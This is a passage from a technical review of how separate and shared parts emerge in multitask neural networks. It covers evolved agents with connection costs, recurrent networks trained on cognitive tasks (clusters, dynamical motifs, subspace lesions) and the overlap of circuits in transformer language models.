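Later experiments have extended and complicated the result. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also arranged modules into a hierarchy when the task was hierarchical. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) reports that modularity rose steadily with the penalty on long connections in trained networks whose neurons had positions in space. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026)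 reports that evolution instead kept modularity nearly fixed in reservoir networks and favored the lowest-cost networks at that level.

### Modules and forgetting

Shared connections cause another problem when a network learns during its lifetime. If learning a new skill changes connections that an old skill depends on, the network can rapidly lose the old skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, tested whether modules could reduce it.

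Each simulated animal lived for three years, and each year had a summer and a winter of five days each. Each season had its own four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous. The program chose the poisonous ones at random for each lifetime, so the animal had to learn which they were by eating. An animal that still remembered the summer foods when summer returned could avoid the poison at once.

The network had one input for each of the eight foods, one for reward and one for punishment. Its connections learned by the rule

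$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, m_i\, a_i\, a_j$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of the two neurons, $\eta = 0.04$ sets the speed of learning, and $m_i$ is a signal from special modulatory neurons. If $m_i$ is zero, the connection does not change. A network could therefore protect what it knew about winter while learning about summer, provided the two kinds of knowledge used different connections.

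Ellefsen and colleagues ran 100 searches with a penalty on the number of connections and 100 without. With the penalty, the median network had 35.5 connections instead of 82, and $Q$ was higher. In another experiment, they reset all the learned weights at the end of every season. In the median scores below, eating everything or nothing scores 0.5, and perfect choices score 1.

| Selection | Memory intact | Weights reset each season |
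|---|---|---|
| Performance alone | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| With connection cost | 0.94 | 0.91 |

With the cost, networks benefited from remembering. Without it, they evolved to perform better when they had to forget everything, so what they learned in one season must have been interfering with learning in the next.

It is less clear that modules were responsible, because fewer connections also correlated with better performance. Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledge that sparse wiring itself may have reduced forgetting. The split they measured was between the reward and punishment inputs and the food inputs, not between summer and winter. It occurred in 31% of runs with the connection cost and 4% without. In the other runs with the cost, the median $Q$ was 0.25, only slightly above the 0.20 for runs without it. The cost reduced interference between the seasons, but each season may not have had its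 own module.

The task again made separation easy, because the summer and winter foods had different inputs. Ellefsen and colleagues leave open whether the method would work when skills share inputs. In *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, Velez and Clune (2017) took a more direct approach, simulating a chemical that spreads from a source and modulates learning nearby.

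### Specialised and all-purpose neurons in robots

Evolution can also produce specialised and general-purpose neurons in the same network. In *Specialization or Generalization*, presented at the ALIFE 2024 conference on artificial life, Godin-Dubois, Cussat-Blanc and Duthen evolved pairs of simulated robots that had to communicate by sound. One robot saw a single red or blue object. The other, in a separate arena, had to touch whichever of two objects was the same colour. Both robots had identical networks, so the same network had to work for both sender and receiver. Robots also scored higher if they used less energy, and long connections used the most.

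The researchers ran 50 searches of 1,000 generations, and 46% produced robots that solved all four arrangements of the objects. They examined the best robot from each search with a procedure based on fMRI. They held the robot still, presented a sight or sound for 50 time steps, removed it for 50 more, and repeated this three times. They used a statistical test to identify the neurons whose activity had changed, then grouped those that responded to the same kinds of stimulus.

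Many networks had neurons that responded only to sights or only to sounds. Neurons that responded to every kind of stimulus appeared in 72% of the networks, and those networks tended to score higher. Few neurons specialised in the sending or receiving role. In half of the runs, exactly the same neurons responded to sounds in both roles.

This evidence for modules is weaker than the retina experiment's. Godin-Dubois and colleagues grouped neurons by their responses, regardless of their connections, and a neuron can respond to a sound without affecting what the robot does. The statistical test may also have overcounted the neurons that responded to everything, because a neuron's activity at one time step strongly resembles its activity at the next, so the 150 measurements from three presentations are far from independent. Every search included the energy cost, so we can't tell whether the cost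 produced the specialised neurons.

### A sparsity penalty in a trained network

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (October 2026) tested a similar pressure in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. They trained their networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Each network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It received two binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computed $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ at once, with separate output neurons for each result.

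The researchers added a penalty that grows with the absolute size of the weights. Penalties on absolute size tend to remove weights, while penalties on squared size mostly shrink them. Suppose the training error for a single weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-0.3)^2$, so the best value without a penalty is 0.3. Adding a penalty of $0.5|w|$ moves the best value to exactly 0, while adding $0.5w^2$ moves it to 0.15.

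Shi and colleagues silenced each weight in turn and measured how much each result changed, to find which weights mattered for each rule. With no penalty, most weights in the third hidden layer influenced several rules. The median score for how strongly a weight's influence concentrated on one rule in that layer was 0.28 with no penalty, 0.48 with a weak penalty and 0.88 with a stronger one. The first layer remained comparatively unspecialised. Penalties on squared size produced larger and less selective sets of weights.

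The researchers then kept only the weights most important for one rule and silenced the rest. Performance remained high on that rule and fell on the others. Part of the fall was inevitable because each rule has its own output neurons. A weight leading to the output for $ab$ can't affect the result for $a+b$, so keeping only the weights for addition disconnects the output for multiplication. The concentration of influence in the hidden layers is better evidence of specialisation.

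Shi and colleagues also reassembled the parts. They computed $a(a+b)$ in two ways, first by feeding the output of the addition part, together with $a$, into the multiplication part, and then by adding the results for $a^2$ and $ab$. At the stronger penalties, both routes did at least as well as the full network. This supports modular explanation, since the parts kept their function in new combinations. But the researchers chose the combinations and converted the intermediate results to clean binary numbers, so the intact network may compute $a(a+b)$ in some other way. Parts obtained without a penalty could also be recombined, but they were much larger.

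### When the search fails to find a shared network

If evolution fails to produce one network for several tasks, the tasks may be impossible to combine, or the search may have missed a network that would work. *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (Claret, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell these explanations apart. The researchers evolved small networks, with about ten hidden neurons in one layer, to perform five logic tasks (XOR, AND, OR, NAND and NOR) with the same weights. NAND and NOR give the opposite answers to AND and OR, respectively.

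All five tasks have the same two inputs but require different answers. If both inputs are 1, for example, AND requires 1 and XOR requires 0. The network therefore needs something besides the inputs to distinguish the tasks. The agent that sorts objects and balances a pole doesn't have this problem, because falling objects and poles usually produce different sensor readings. Claret and colleagues chose four numbers by hand to signal each task. Three of them adjust the neurons' gains, thresholds and outputs, by amounts that depend on evolved sensitivities. The fourth can reverse the final answer, which turns AND into NAND.

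XOR caused the difficulty because its output must be low, high and low when its two inputs add up to 0, 1 and 2. The researchers first used tanh, an S-shaped activation function, for every neuron and task. As its input rises, a tanh neuron's output can only rise or only fall. If it is high for a total of 1, it is also high for 0 or 2, so it gets at least one of the four input patterns wrong. A sine function can rise and then fall, and $\sin(\pi x/2)$ is 0, 1 and 0 for those totals.

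Several neurons can solve the problem together without a sine function. If one switches on when the total exceeds 0.5 and another when it exceeds 1.5, subtracting the second output from the first gives 0, 1 and 0 for totals of 0, 1 and 2. A network of tanh neurons can approximate this, but a search has to find both thresholds and the right output weights while keeping the other four tasks working.

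| Method | Activation | Runs that solved all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution, indirect encoding | tanh for every task | 0 of 54 |
| Evolution, indirect encoding | sine for XOR, tanh for the others | 30 of 30 |
| Evolution, direct encoding | tanh for every task | 23 of 30 |
| Gradient descent | tanh for every task | 30 of 30 |

Evolution changes the network's weights directly under direct encoding, and changes a second network that generates those weights under indirect encoding. Gradient descent produced a network with tanh neurons that can perform all five tasks, so the poor results on XOR in the failed runs do not mean that the tasks are incompatible.

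We can't attribute the whole difference between 0 of 54 and 30 of 30 to gradient descent, because the encoding differed too. It is fairer to compare gradient descent with evolution using the direct encoding, which succeeded in 23 of 30 runs. That difference narrowly misses the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. But the gap was much wider on a three-input version, where gradient descent always succeeded and evolution with tanh succeeded in 26.7% of runs. Adding a second hidden layer let evolution with tanh solve the original five tasks every time.

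Choosing an activation for each task was not essential either, since every run succeeded when the networks used sine for all five. On harder sets of tasks, though, choosing one for each task worked more often. When Claret and colleagues made the task signals identical for all tasks, no run succeeded.

The successful networks use one set of weights for every task, but not necessarily the same neurons. The task signals can reduce a neuron's output almost to zero in one task and leave it high in another, which would divide the network into overlapping or even separate groups of neurons. Researchers could measure how much the tasks share by lesioning neurons under each task signal.

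The choice of search method can also affect which tasks a shared network does well. In *Discovering a Single Neural Network Controller for Multiple Tasks with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Pagliuca (2025) gave one recurrent network with ten internal neurons four unrelated problems. Of the two most successful algorithms, one did better at parity and balancing two poles, while the other did better at navigation and minimising mathematical functions.

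In the retina experiment, selection for performance alone did not find networks with separate left and right modules, although such networks can do the task perfectly. The networks a search finds depend on which ones it can reach easily and what it selects for besides performance.

### Which conditions favour separate parts

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can isolate every cause.

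| Experiment | Relation between tasks | Connection cost | How the network distinguishes tasks | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic circuits | Same sub-problems, combined differently | Not varied | It evolves again after each change | Evolution |
| Eight-pixel retina | Two separable halves of one task | With and without | Separate inputs for each half | Evolution |
| Summer and winter foods | Separate facts to learn | With and without | Separate inputs for each season | Evolution and learning |
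| Communicating robots | Two roles in one task | Always present | Sights and sounds | Evolution |
| Five arithmetic rules | Some shared operations | Penalty on weights, varied | Separate outputs | Gradient descent |
| Five logic tasks | Conflicting answers to the same inputs | Not varied | Hand-set signals | Evolution and gradient descent |

The evidence is strongest for connection costs, because in three of the experiments the researchers varied the cost and kept the task the same. In all three, the tasks or sub-problems also had separate inputs or outputs, which gave the network places to divide. Nobody has shown that a connection cost would also produce modules in an agent that uses the same sensors and motors for everything.

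In such an agent, a connection cost might even encourage sharing. The agent that sorts objects and balances a pole has 22 connections to, from and between its two interneurons. A separate pair of interneurons for each task would need 44. If both tasks can track an object in the same way, sharing one pair saves connections. A connection cost should therefore favour separate parts for computations that differ between tasks and shared parts for those that don't. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' networks, which have shared early layers and specialised later ones. Researchers could test this prediction by giving the agent more interneurons and evolving it with and without the cost.

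## Recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks

Many of the tasks neuroscientists give animals share steps, such as holding an angle in memory or choosing the stronger of two signals. Researchers can train a network on many of these tasks to see whether it forms separate parts for different steps and shared parts for steps that recur. They looked for such parts first among groups of neurons, then among attractors, and most recently in subspaces.

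### Twenty tasks in one network

Yang and colleagues began this line of work in 2019 by training recurrent networks of 256 units (artificial neurons) to each perform 20 tasks. In the Anti task, the network receives a direction and has to respond in the opposite one. In the decision task DM1, it receives two directions at once and has to respond in the stronger one. Other tasks add a delay, so the network has to retain what it received. Each task has its own rule input, which tells the network which task to do. The agent that sorts objects and balances a pole gets no such signal. Yang and colleagues presented the tasks in random order and adjusted all the weights by gradient descent.

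To find out which units took part in which task, they measured how much each unit's output changed from one stimulus to another, with noise switched off. For unit $i$ and tasks A and B, the fractional task variance is

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B)=\frac{V_i(A)-V_i(B)}{V_i(A)+V_i(B)}$$

where $V_i(A)$ is the variance of the unit's output across the stimuli of task A. The result is 1 if the output varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both.

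Suppose a unit's outputs for three stimuli are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in task A, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in task B. The outputs are four times as spread out in task A, so their variance is 16 times as large. The fractional task variance is therefore (16 − 1)/(16 + 1) ≈ 0.88, which means the unit is selective mainly for task A.

For Anti and DM1, most units scored close to 1 or −1, with few in between. When Yang and colleagues grouped units by their variance on all 20 tasks, they found about 15 clusters in one network. But a unit's output can vary with the stimulus without affecting the response, so they also lesioned each cluster by cutting its outgoing connections. Lesioning one cluster impaired the Anti tasks and left most other tasks intact. Another cluster was used in both immediate and delayed decisions.

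Two further tasks show specialised and shared groups side by side. In both, stimuli arrive on two sensory channels, and the rule input specifies which channel to use for the decision.

| Lesioned group | Decisions from channel 1 | Decisions from channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Fail | Intact |
| Group 2 | Intact | Fail |
| Group 12 | Impaired | Impaired |

Groups 1 and 2 show a double dissociation. Each selects the signal from a different channel and passes it to group 12, which computes the decision for both tasks.

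### When the clusters disappear

Yang and colleagues then trained networks with 256 combinations of settings. The activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its output, mattered most. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, is always positive and has no upper limit, while tanh levels off at −1 and 1. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or the similar function ReLU had over five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that cuts off negative outputs, had two clusters, the minimum the clustering method could return.

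Penalizing the absolute size of the weights made less difference. Shi and colleagues later found such a penalty decisive in their arithmetic networks, but all of those networks used ReLU units.

When networks learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protected the connections important for earlier tasks, many more units served both channel-selection tasks than when networks learned all the tasks at once. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks showed the same pattern. The clean clusters may therefore be typical of networks that, unlike laboratory animals, learn everything at once.

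Tanh networks without clusters could still do the tasks. Yang and colleagues suggested studying such networks through the activity of all their units together.

### Dynamical motifs

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) took this approach with a simplified set of 15 tasks to find out why damage to one cluster would impair a whole family of tasks.

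Their method depends on fixed points, which are states that a network stays in while its input is constant. A stable fixed point is an attractor. An unstable one is like the top of a ridge, where a small push sends a ball down one side or the other. The inputs in these tasks change only between periods, for instance when a stimulus disappears, so researchers can find the fixed points for each period separately. Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motif" for the activity around a set of fixed points that performs one computation, such as storing an angle.

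A network that has to remember any angle needs a resting state for every angle. Driscoll and colleagues found these states arranged in a ring, called a ring attractor. Activity returns to the ring if noise pushes it off, but nothing pushes it along the ring, so it stays at the remembered angle after the stimulus has gone.

The network must also avoid responding too soon. During the memory period, the ring lies in directions of activity that don't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring tilts. In a simplified case with one output that depends only on height, a level ring has no effect on the output, but tilting it gives the remembered angles different heights and therefore different outputs.

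To test whether two tasks used the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the input for one task into the input for the other:

$$u(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,u_A + \alpha\,u_B$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found the fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed points moved smoothly and kept the same stability, the two tasks shared a motif. If the fixed points jumped or changed stability, the researchers counted the motifs as separate. They acknowledge that the fixed points might have moved smoothly along a different path between the two inputs, so the test is better at showing that tasks share a motif than that they don't.

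They applied it to a network that performed both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti. In MemoryPro, the network responds in the remembered direction, and in MemoryAnti it responds in the opposite direction. While the stimulus is present, a small shift in an unstable fixed point sends the activity towards a different stable point in each task. After that, both tasks use the same ring, where position corresponds to the response direction. A stimulus at 90 degrees in MemoryPro and one at 270 degrees in MemoryAnti therefore lead to the same part of the ring.

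The evolved agent that catches circles and balances poles also starts its two tasks differently and then uses the same attractors for both. It has only two interneurons, so sharing was hard to avoid. But Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks nearly ten times larger than their usual ones, without noise, and these still shared motifs. Trained networks can therefore share attractors between tasks even when they have many more units than they need.

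In the networks trained on all 15 tasks, the tasks that required memory of an angle reused a ring attractor. Two category tasks required memory only of which half of the circle the stimulus was in, and they shared a pair of point attractors. Tasks that required memory of the stimulus's strength as well as its angle used a plane of fixed points. Some tasks had a motif of their own, including one in which the network had to respond immediately in the direction opposite the stimulus.

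### Lesions and new combinations

Driscoll and colleagues grouped the units by their variance in each period of each task, then lesioned some of the clusters. Silencing one cluster impaired only delayed-response tasks. The fixed points for the stimulus period hardly moved, but the ring no longer tilted far enough towards the output. Silencing a cluster active in Anti tasks left the fixed points of MemoryPro almost unchanged. A lesion thus impaired a family of tasks when it disrupted a motif they all shared.

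The clusters match the motifs only approximately. The number of clusters depends on where the researchers set the boundaries between them, and in two of the six lesions they describe, they silenced two neighbouring clusters together.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether a network could combine motifs it had already learned to do a new task, MemoryAnti. They trained networks on different sets of tasks, then froze every weight except those from the MemoryAnti rule input, which left one trainable weight per unit. They trained five networks for each starting condition.

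| Tasks learned first | Useful motifs available | Learning of MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 others | Anti and memory | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Anti and memory | About as fast |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory | Slower and more variable |
| None | None | Slow or unsuccessful |

Fast learning here does not by itself prove that the network reused a motif. The rule input stays on throughout a trial, so training its weights is equivalent to giving every unit a new bias, and new biases can create new fixed points. They did so in networks that had never learned an Anti task.

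The better evidence comes from changing one task's input into the other's after training. In networks that had learned DelayAnti, the fixed points for the new task were continuous with the old ones. In networks that hadn't, the fixed points were discontinuous during the stimulus period, but MemoryAnti still used the old memory ring. These networks combined a new part with an old one that kept its function, as a modular explanation requires.

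For two tasks that required networks to compare a pair of directions, training only the rule input worked less well than training all the weights. Both tasks had unusual motifs, so the networks had less to reuse. *Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning* describes a less restrictive method. Its learning rule preserves the dynamics in the subspaces that earlier tasks use and directs conflicting new dynamics into other subspaces, but networks can still reuse motifs.

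It is unclear how well these findings apply to agents with bodies. In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, the neurobiologist Kanaka Rajan describes recurrent networks as "disembodied bags of neurons" and asks whether the same network could run a robot. The responses of Driscoll and colleagues' networks never affect their later input, whereas an evolved agent's movements keep changing its input, so its activity rarely settles. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not work well for tasks with continuously changing input, such as tracking.

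### Modules that a rotation hides

Tanh networks shared motifs too. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that these networks also had clusters, but "not aligned to unit axes", meaning that each module was a direction of activity involving many units.

Suppose a network has two units and holds two values, $x$ for one task and $y$ for another. The outputs of the units are

$$h_1=\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2=\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}$$

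Both units depend equally on both values. The rest of the network can still recover each value exactly:

$$x=\frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y=\frac{h_1-h_2}{\sqrt2}$$

If $x=3$ and $y=1$, then $h_1 \approx 2.83$ and $h_2 \approx 1.41$. Now compare two lesions:

| Lesion | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Recovered $x$ | Recovered $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |
| Silence unit 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
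| Remove the $x$ direction | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |

Silencing unit 1 damages both values, so a researcher who lesioned single units would conclude that the two tasks are inseparable. Removing the $x$ direction changes the outputs of both units but leaves $y$ intact. The network has two modules, which become visible if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this idea into a test with three levels. At the unit level, each task must have its own set of units. At the orthogonal level, the researchers may first rotate the axes, as in the example. At the linear level, they may also stretch and slant them, so the directions for the two tasks need not be at right angles.

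The linear level can separate variables that no rotation can. If $h_1=x+y$ and $h_2=y$, then changing $x$ moves the activity along the first axis, while changing $y$ moves it diagonally. These directions are 45 degrees apart, but rotated axes stay at right angles. With slanted axes, we can remove either value and leave the other unchanged. Saha and colleagues limited how unevenly the map could stretch different directions.

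At each level, they searched for a map that divides the network's activity into one subspace for task A, another for task B and a remainder. They adjusted the map until linear readouts could produce the correct response to each task from that task's subspace alone. To test the map, they ran the original network on new trials and set activity in one subspace to zero at every time step.

### The double dissociation index

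Saha and colleagues summarise the lesions in one number:

$$\mathrm{DDI}=\max\big(0,\; \min(S_A,S_B)-\max(C_A,C_B)\big)$$

$S_A$ is the drop in accuracy on task A when the researchers remove task A's subspace. $C_A$ is the drop on task A when they remove task B's subspace, which should not reduce accuracy on A. $S_B$ and $C_B$ are the corresponding drops for task B. The score is high only if removing each subspace greatly reduces accuracy on its own task and barely reduces accuracy on the other.

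One set of ten tanh networks makes a convenient example. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal specified which of the two to report. These are the average results at the linear level:

| Subspace removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the unintended ones are 0.036 and 0.026. The index is 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28. This is high given that a lesion that reduced the network to guessing, which is right half the time, would lower accuracy by only about 0.37. The index stayed near zero at the unit and orthogonal levels.

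Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 of Yang and colleagues' tasks. Both the softplus and the tanh networks exceeded 95% accuracy on every task. The main result is that 74% of the units in the softplus networks were specialised for the Anti or DM1 task, compared with 30% in the tanh networks, as measured by fractional task variance.

| Level | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
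|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of whole units raised the index for tanh units from zero to only 0.08, so a poor choice of units does not fully explain the zero. A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random guessing would be right a fifth of the time, and a lesion that reduced a network to guessing would lower its accuracy by about 0.75. Lesions in the softplus networks come close to this drop, whereas the separation in the tanh networks is clear but partial.

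The softplus score is slightly lower at the linear level than at the orthogonal level. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map must do at least as well as the best rotation, and the search evidently did not find it. Small differences between the levels therefore mean little.

### Why the activation function matters

Driscoll and colleagues suggest that modules line up with single units when outputs cannot be negative and training penalises activity. A small calculation shows why. Let $x$ and $y$ each be −1 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and let the penalty be the average sum of the squared outputs. Two units can represent $x$ and $y$ separately or as the rotated mixture from the earlier example. If outputs cannot be negative, each unit must add a constant to bring its lowest output up to zero.

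| | Separate units | Rotated mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs can be negative | 2 | 2 |
| Outputs cannot be negative | 4 | 6 |

With tanh units, mixing adds no penalty, so training favors neither arrangement. With non-negative units, the mixture has a higher penalty because its lowest value is −1.41 instead of −1, so it needs a larger constant to stay non-negative.

The advantage depends on which values occur together. If $x$ and $y$ were never both −1, the first mixed unit would need no constant, and mixing would use less energy than separating. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) gives exact conditions of this kind for linear networks with non-negative, energy-efficient units. The conditions depend on how widely the combinations of values are spread and do not require the values to be statistically independent.

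This explanation is probably incomplete. The version of tanh that cuts off negative outputs also produced few clusters in Yang and colleagues' networks, so non-negative outputs aren't always enough.

Tanh networks can also develop specialised units. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained a tanh network to remember two bits while minimising the mutual information between two subgroups of its units, and the subgroups developed distinct functions. The training objective imposed this separation, whereas Saha and colleagues looked for modules in networks that were not trained to have them.

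### Does the map find modules or impose them?

Saha and colleagues' map has tens of thousands of adjustable parameters, and they fitted it with the two tasks in mind. Could such a flexible map produce a separation in any network?

It can't do so just by relabelling the activity, because the lesions act on the original network, whose weights stay the same. If both tasks depended on every direction of activity, removing any direction would harm both. But a 256-dimensional space has a vast number of subspaces, and a search might find two that separate the tasks even if the network is not organised around them.

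Saha and colleagues tested this possibility in the motion and colour networks. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the fitted maps, but in different directions, had an average index of 0.0009. Maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.010, compared with 0.261 for maps fitted to the true answers, so flexibility alone does not explain the higher index.

They did not run these controls on Anti and DM1, where the fitting procedure also made it easier to find a map that separated the tasks. The procedure started with the units already ranked by fractional task variance. Every 100 rounds of training, it estimated how well the current map separated the two tasks, and it kept the best version. Testing on new trials guards against a map that fits chance patterns in the old ones, but the procedure still selected for separation. The scores of 0.37 and 0.47 are best read as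 estimates of how far the two tasks can be separated, and they don't establish that the network is built from those two parts.

Removing the rule input signal that specifies Anti could also make the network fail at Anti but still perform DM1, even if both tasks used the same mechanism. In the motion and colour networks, removing the single direction that best predicted the context changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so loss of the context signal is unlikely to explain the result there. The same check would be useful for Anti and DM1.

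The motion and colour networks also show why the lesions were necessary. Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal well and another that did the same for colour, but removing either had almost no effect on accuracy. Selective damage appeared only when they removed larger subspaces, and the index levelled off at about 15 to 20 dimensions. These results, like those on the mutual information of single neurons, show that activity can carry information the network doesn't need for its response.

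Saha and colleagues also tested the method on a vision model, searching for one subspace for the content of an image and another for its artistic style. They judged each subspace by whether images with similar activity in it shared the right property, which is weaker evidence than a lesion would provide. The method separated content from style, but not when they shuffled the labels. It also did not separate an image's content from its category, which is the correct result because anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the category.

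### Tasks that share a computation

Anti and DM1 are the easiest kind of pair to separate. Saha and colleagues chose them because one reverses a direction and the other compares two strengths, although both still have to produce a response through the same output units. An appendix gives the results for two pairs that overlap. In DlyDM1, a delay separates the two stimuli that the network must compare. In CtxDM1, the network makes the same comparison but has to ignore a second sensory channel. These are the highest scores at the linear level across all the settings they tried:

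| Pair | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM1 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| DM1 and DlyDM1 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| DM1 and CtxDM1 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Saha and colleagues describe the overlapping pairs as non-modular and cite them as evidence that their method doesn't find modules everywhere. The low scores show that the index doesn't always indicate modules, but the networks could still have them.

A perfectly modular network might have one part that compares strengths and another that stores a stimulus during a delay. DM1 needs only the comparison part, while DlyDM1 needs both. If losing a necessary part always lowers a task's score by 0.7, removing the comparison part lowers both scores by that amount, and removing the memory part lowers only the DlyDM1 score. The smallest intended drop and the largest unintended drop are both 0.7, so the index is zero.

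The index therefore measures whether whole tasks are separate, and it can't distinguish a network with shared modules, such as Driscoll and colleagues' motifs, from one with no modules. A fairer test for overlapping tasks would be to find a subspace for each step, such as comparing or remembering, and check whether removing it impairs every task that needs that step and no others. Yang and colleagues came close to such a test at the level of units when they lesioned groups 1, 2 and 12 in their network.

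The motion and colour networks suggest that specialised and shared subspaces can coexist in a tanh network too. When Saha and colleagues removed everything outside the motion and colour subspaces, accuracy fell from 87% to about 72% on both tasks. The part they removed might contain a shared step, such as making the final choice, or backup copies of information from the motion and colour subspaces, and the equal drop fits either explanation.

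## Shared circuits in language models

A language model can correct grammar, add numbers and answer questions about physics with the same fixed weights, so it is multifunctional in the same sense as a small evolved agent. It has far too many neurons to plot their activity on a two-dimensional graph, so researchers look for a circuit, the subset of the model's components responsible for a given behaviour, and compare the circuits for different tasks.

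### How researchers find a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every component adds its output to that list. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which contains thousands of neurons, transforms each token's information separately. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token. The parts, or nodes, of a circuit can be attention heads, whole MLP blocks or single neurons.

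The search starts from pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and require different answers. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", while "The key on the cabinet" should continue with "is". Researchers run the model on the first phrase but give one component the activity it had on the second. If this makes "is" more likely, the component matters for subject-verb agreement.

Testing components one by one takes a separate run for each, so researchers usually estimate the effects all at once:

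$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(a_i - a_i'\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the component's activity on the two inputs, and $m$ is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. The last factor, the gradient, is how fast $m$ changes with activity. If a neuron's activity is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each unit of activity adds 0.4 to $m$, its attribution is 0.6. A neuron that responds to plurals without affecting the verb has an attribution close to zero, because its gradient is close to zero.

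The components with the highest attributions form the circuit. To check it, researchers disable everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

If $m$ is 5 for the whole model, 1 with every component disabled, and 4.2 with only the circuit enabled, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.8.

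Many researchers doubted that single neurons would make useful nodes in a circuit, since a model can spread a concept over many neurons, as in the subspace modules of recurrent networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured each neuron's activity before the block mixes its neurons' outputs. Circuits that used the mixed outputs as nodes were about 100 times larger.

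### An algorithm for two tasks

The best-known early evidence of reuse comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the prompt mentions Matthew and Robert, then has Robert give a ring to someone, and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the other, called Colored Objects, the prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one of them.

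The two circuits contained 32 different attention heads, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word ("Robert" or "pencil"), and "mover" heads later copy a word from the prompt into the answer. Between these steps, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in the name task, while other heads steer them towards the right object in the colour task. Merullo and colleagues concluded that the model uses largely the same algorithm for both tasks.

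They also tried to repair the colour task, on which the model was right only 49.6% of the time. They forced four heads that discourage wrong answers in the name task to focus on the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The rise is not very surprising, because the researchers had pointed those heads at the wrong answers. The mover heads' response is more informative, because it matched what they do in the name task. They gave less weight to the wrong colours, and their effect on the answer roughly tripled.

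An overlap of 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap. Merullo and colleagues mention a circuit for comparing numbers that shares almost no heads with the name circuit, but that is a single comparison, in a smaller model, GPT-2 Small. Their search also left out the MLP blocks.

### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

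For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest attributions. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes selected in at least half the examples. They then measured two properties of the circuits.

Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If the circuit for one sum has 100 nodes and 88 of them are in the addition circuit, that example's share is 88%.

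Specificity concerns whether a task depends more on its own circuit than on the circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani silenced each circuit in turn and calculated

$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

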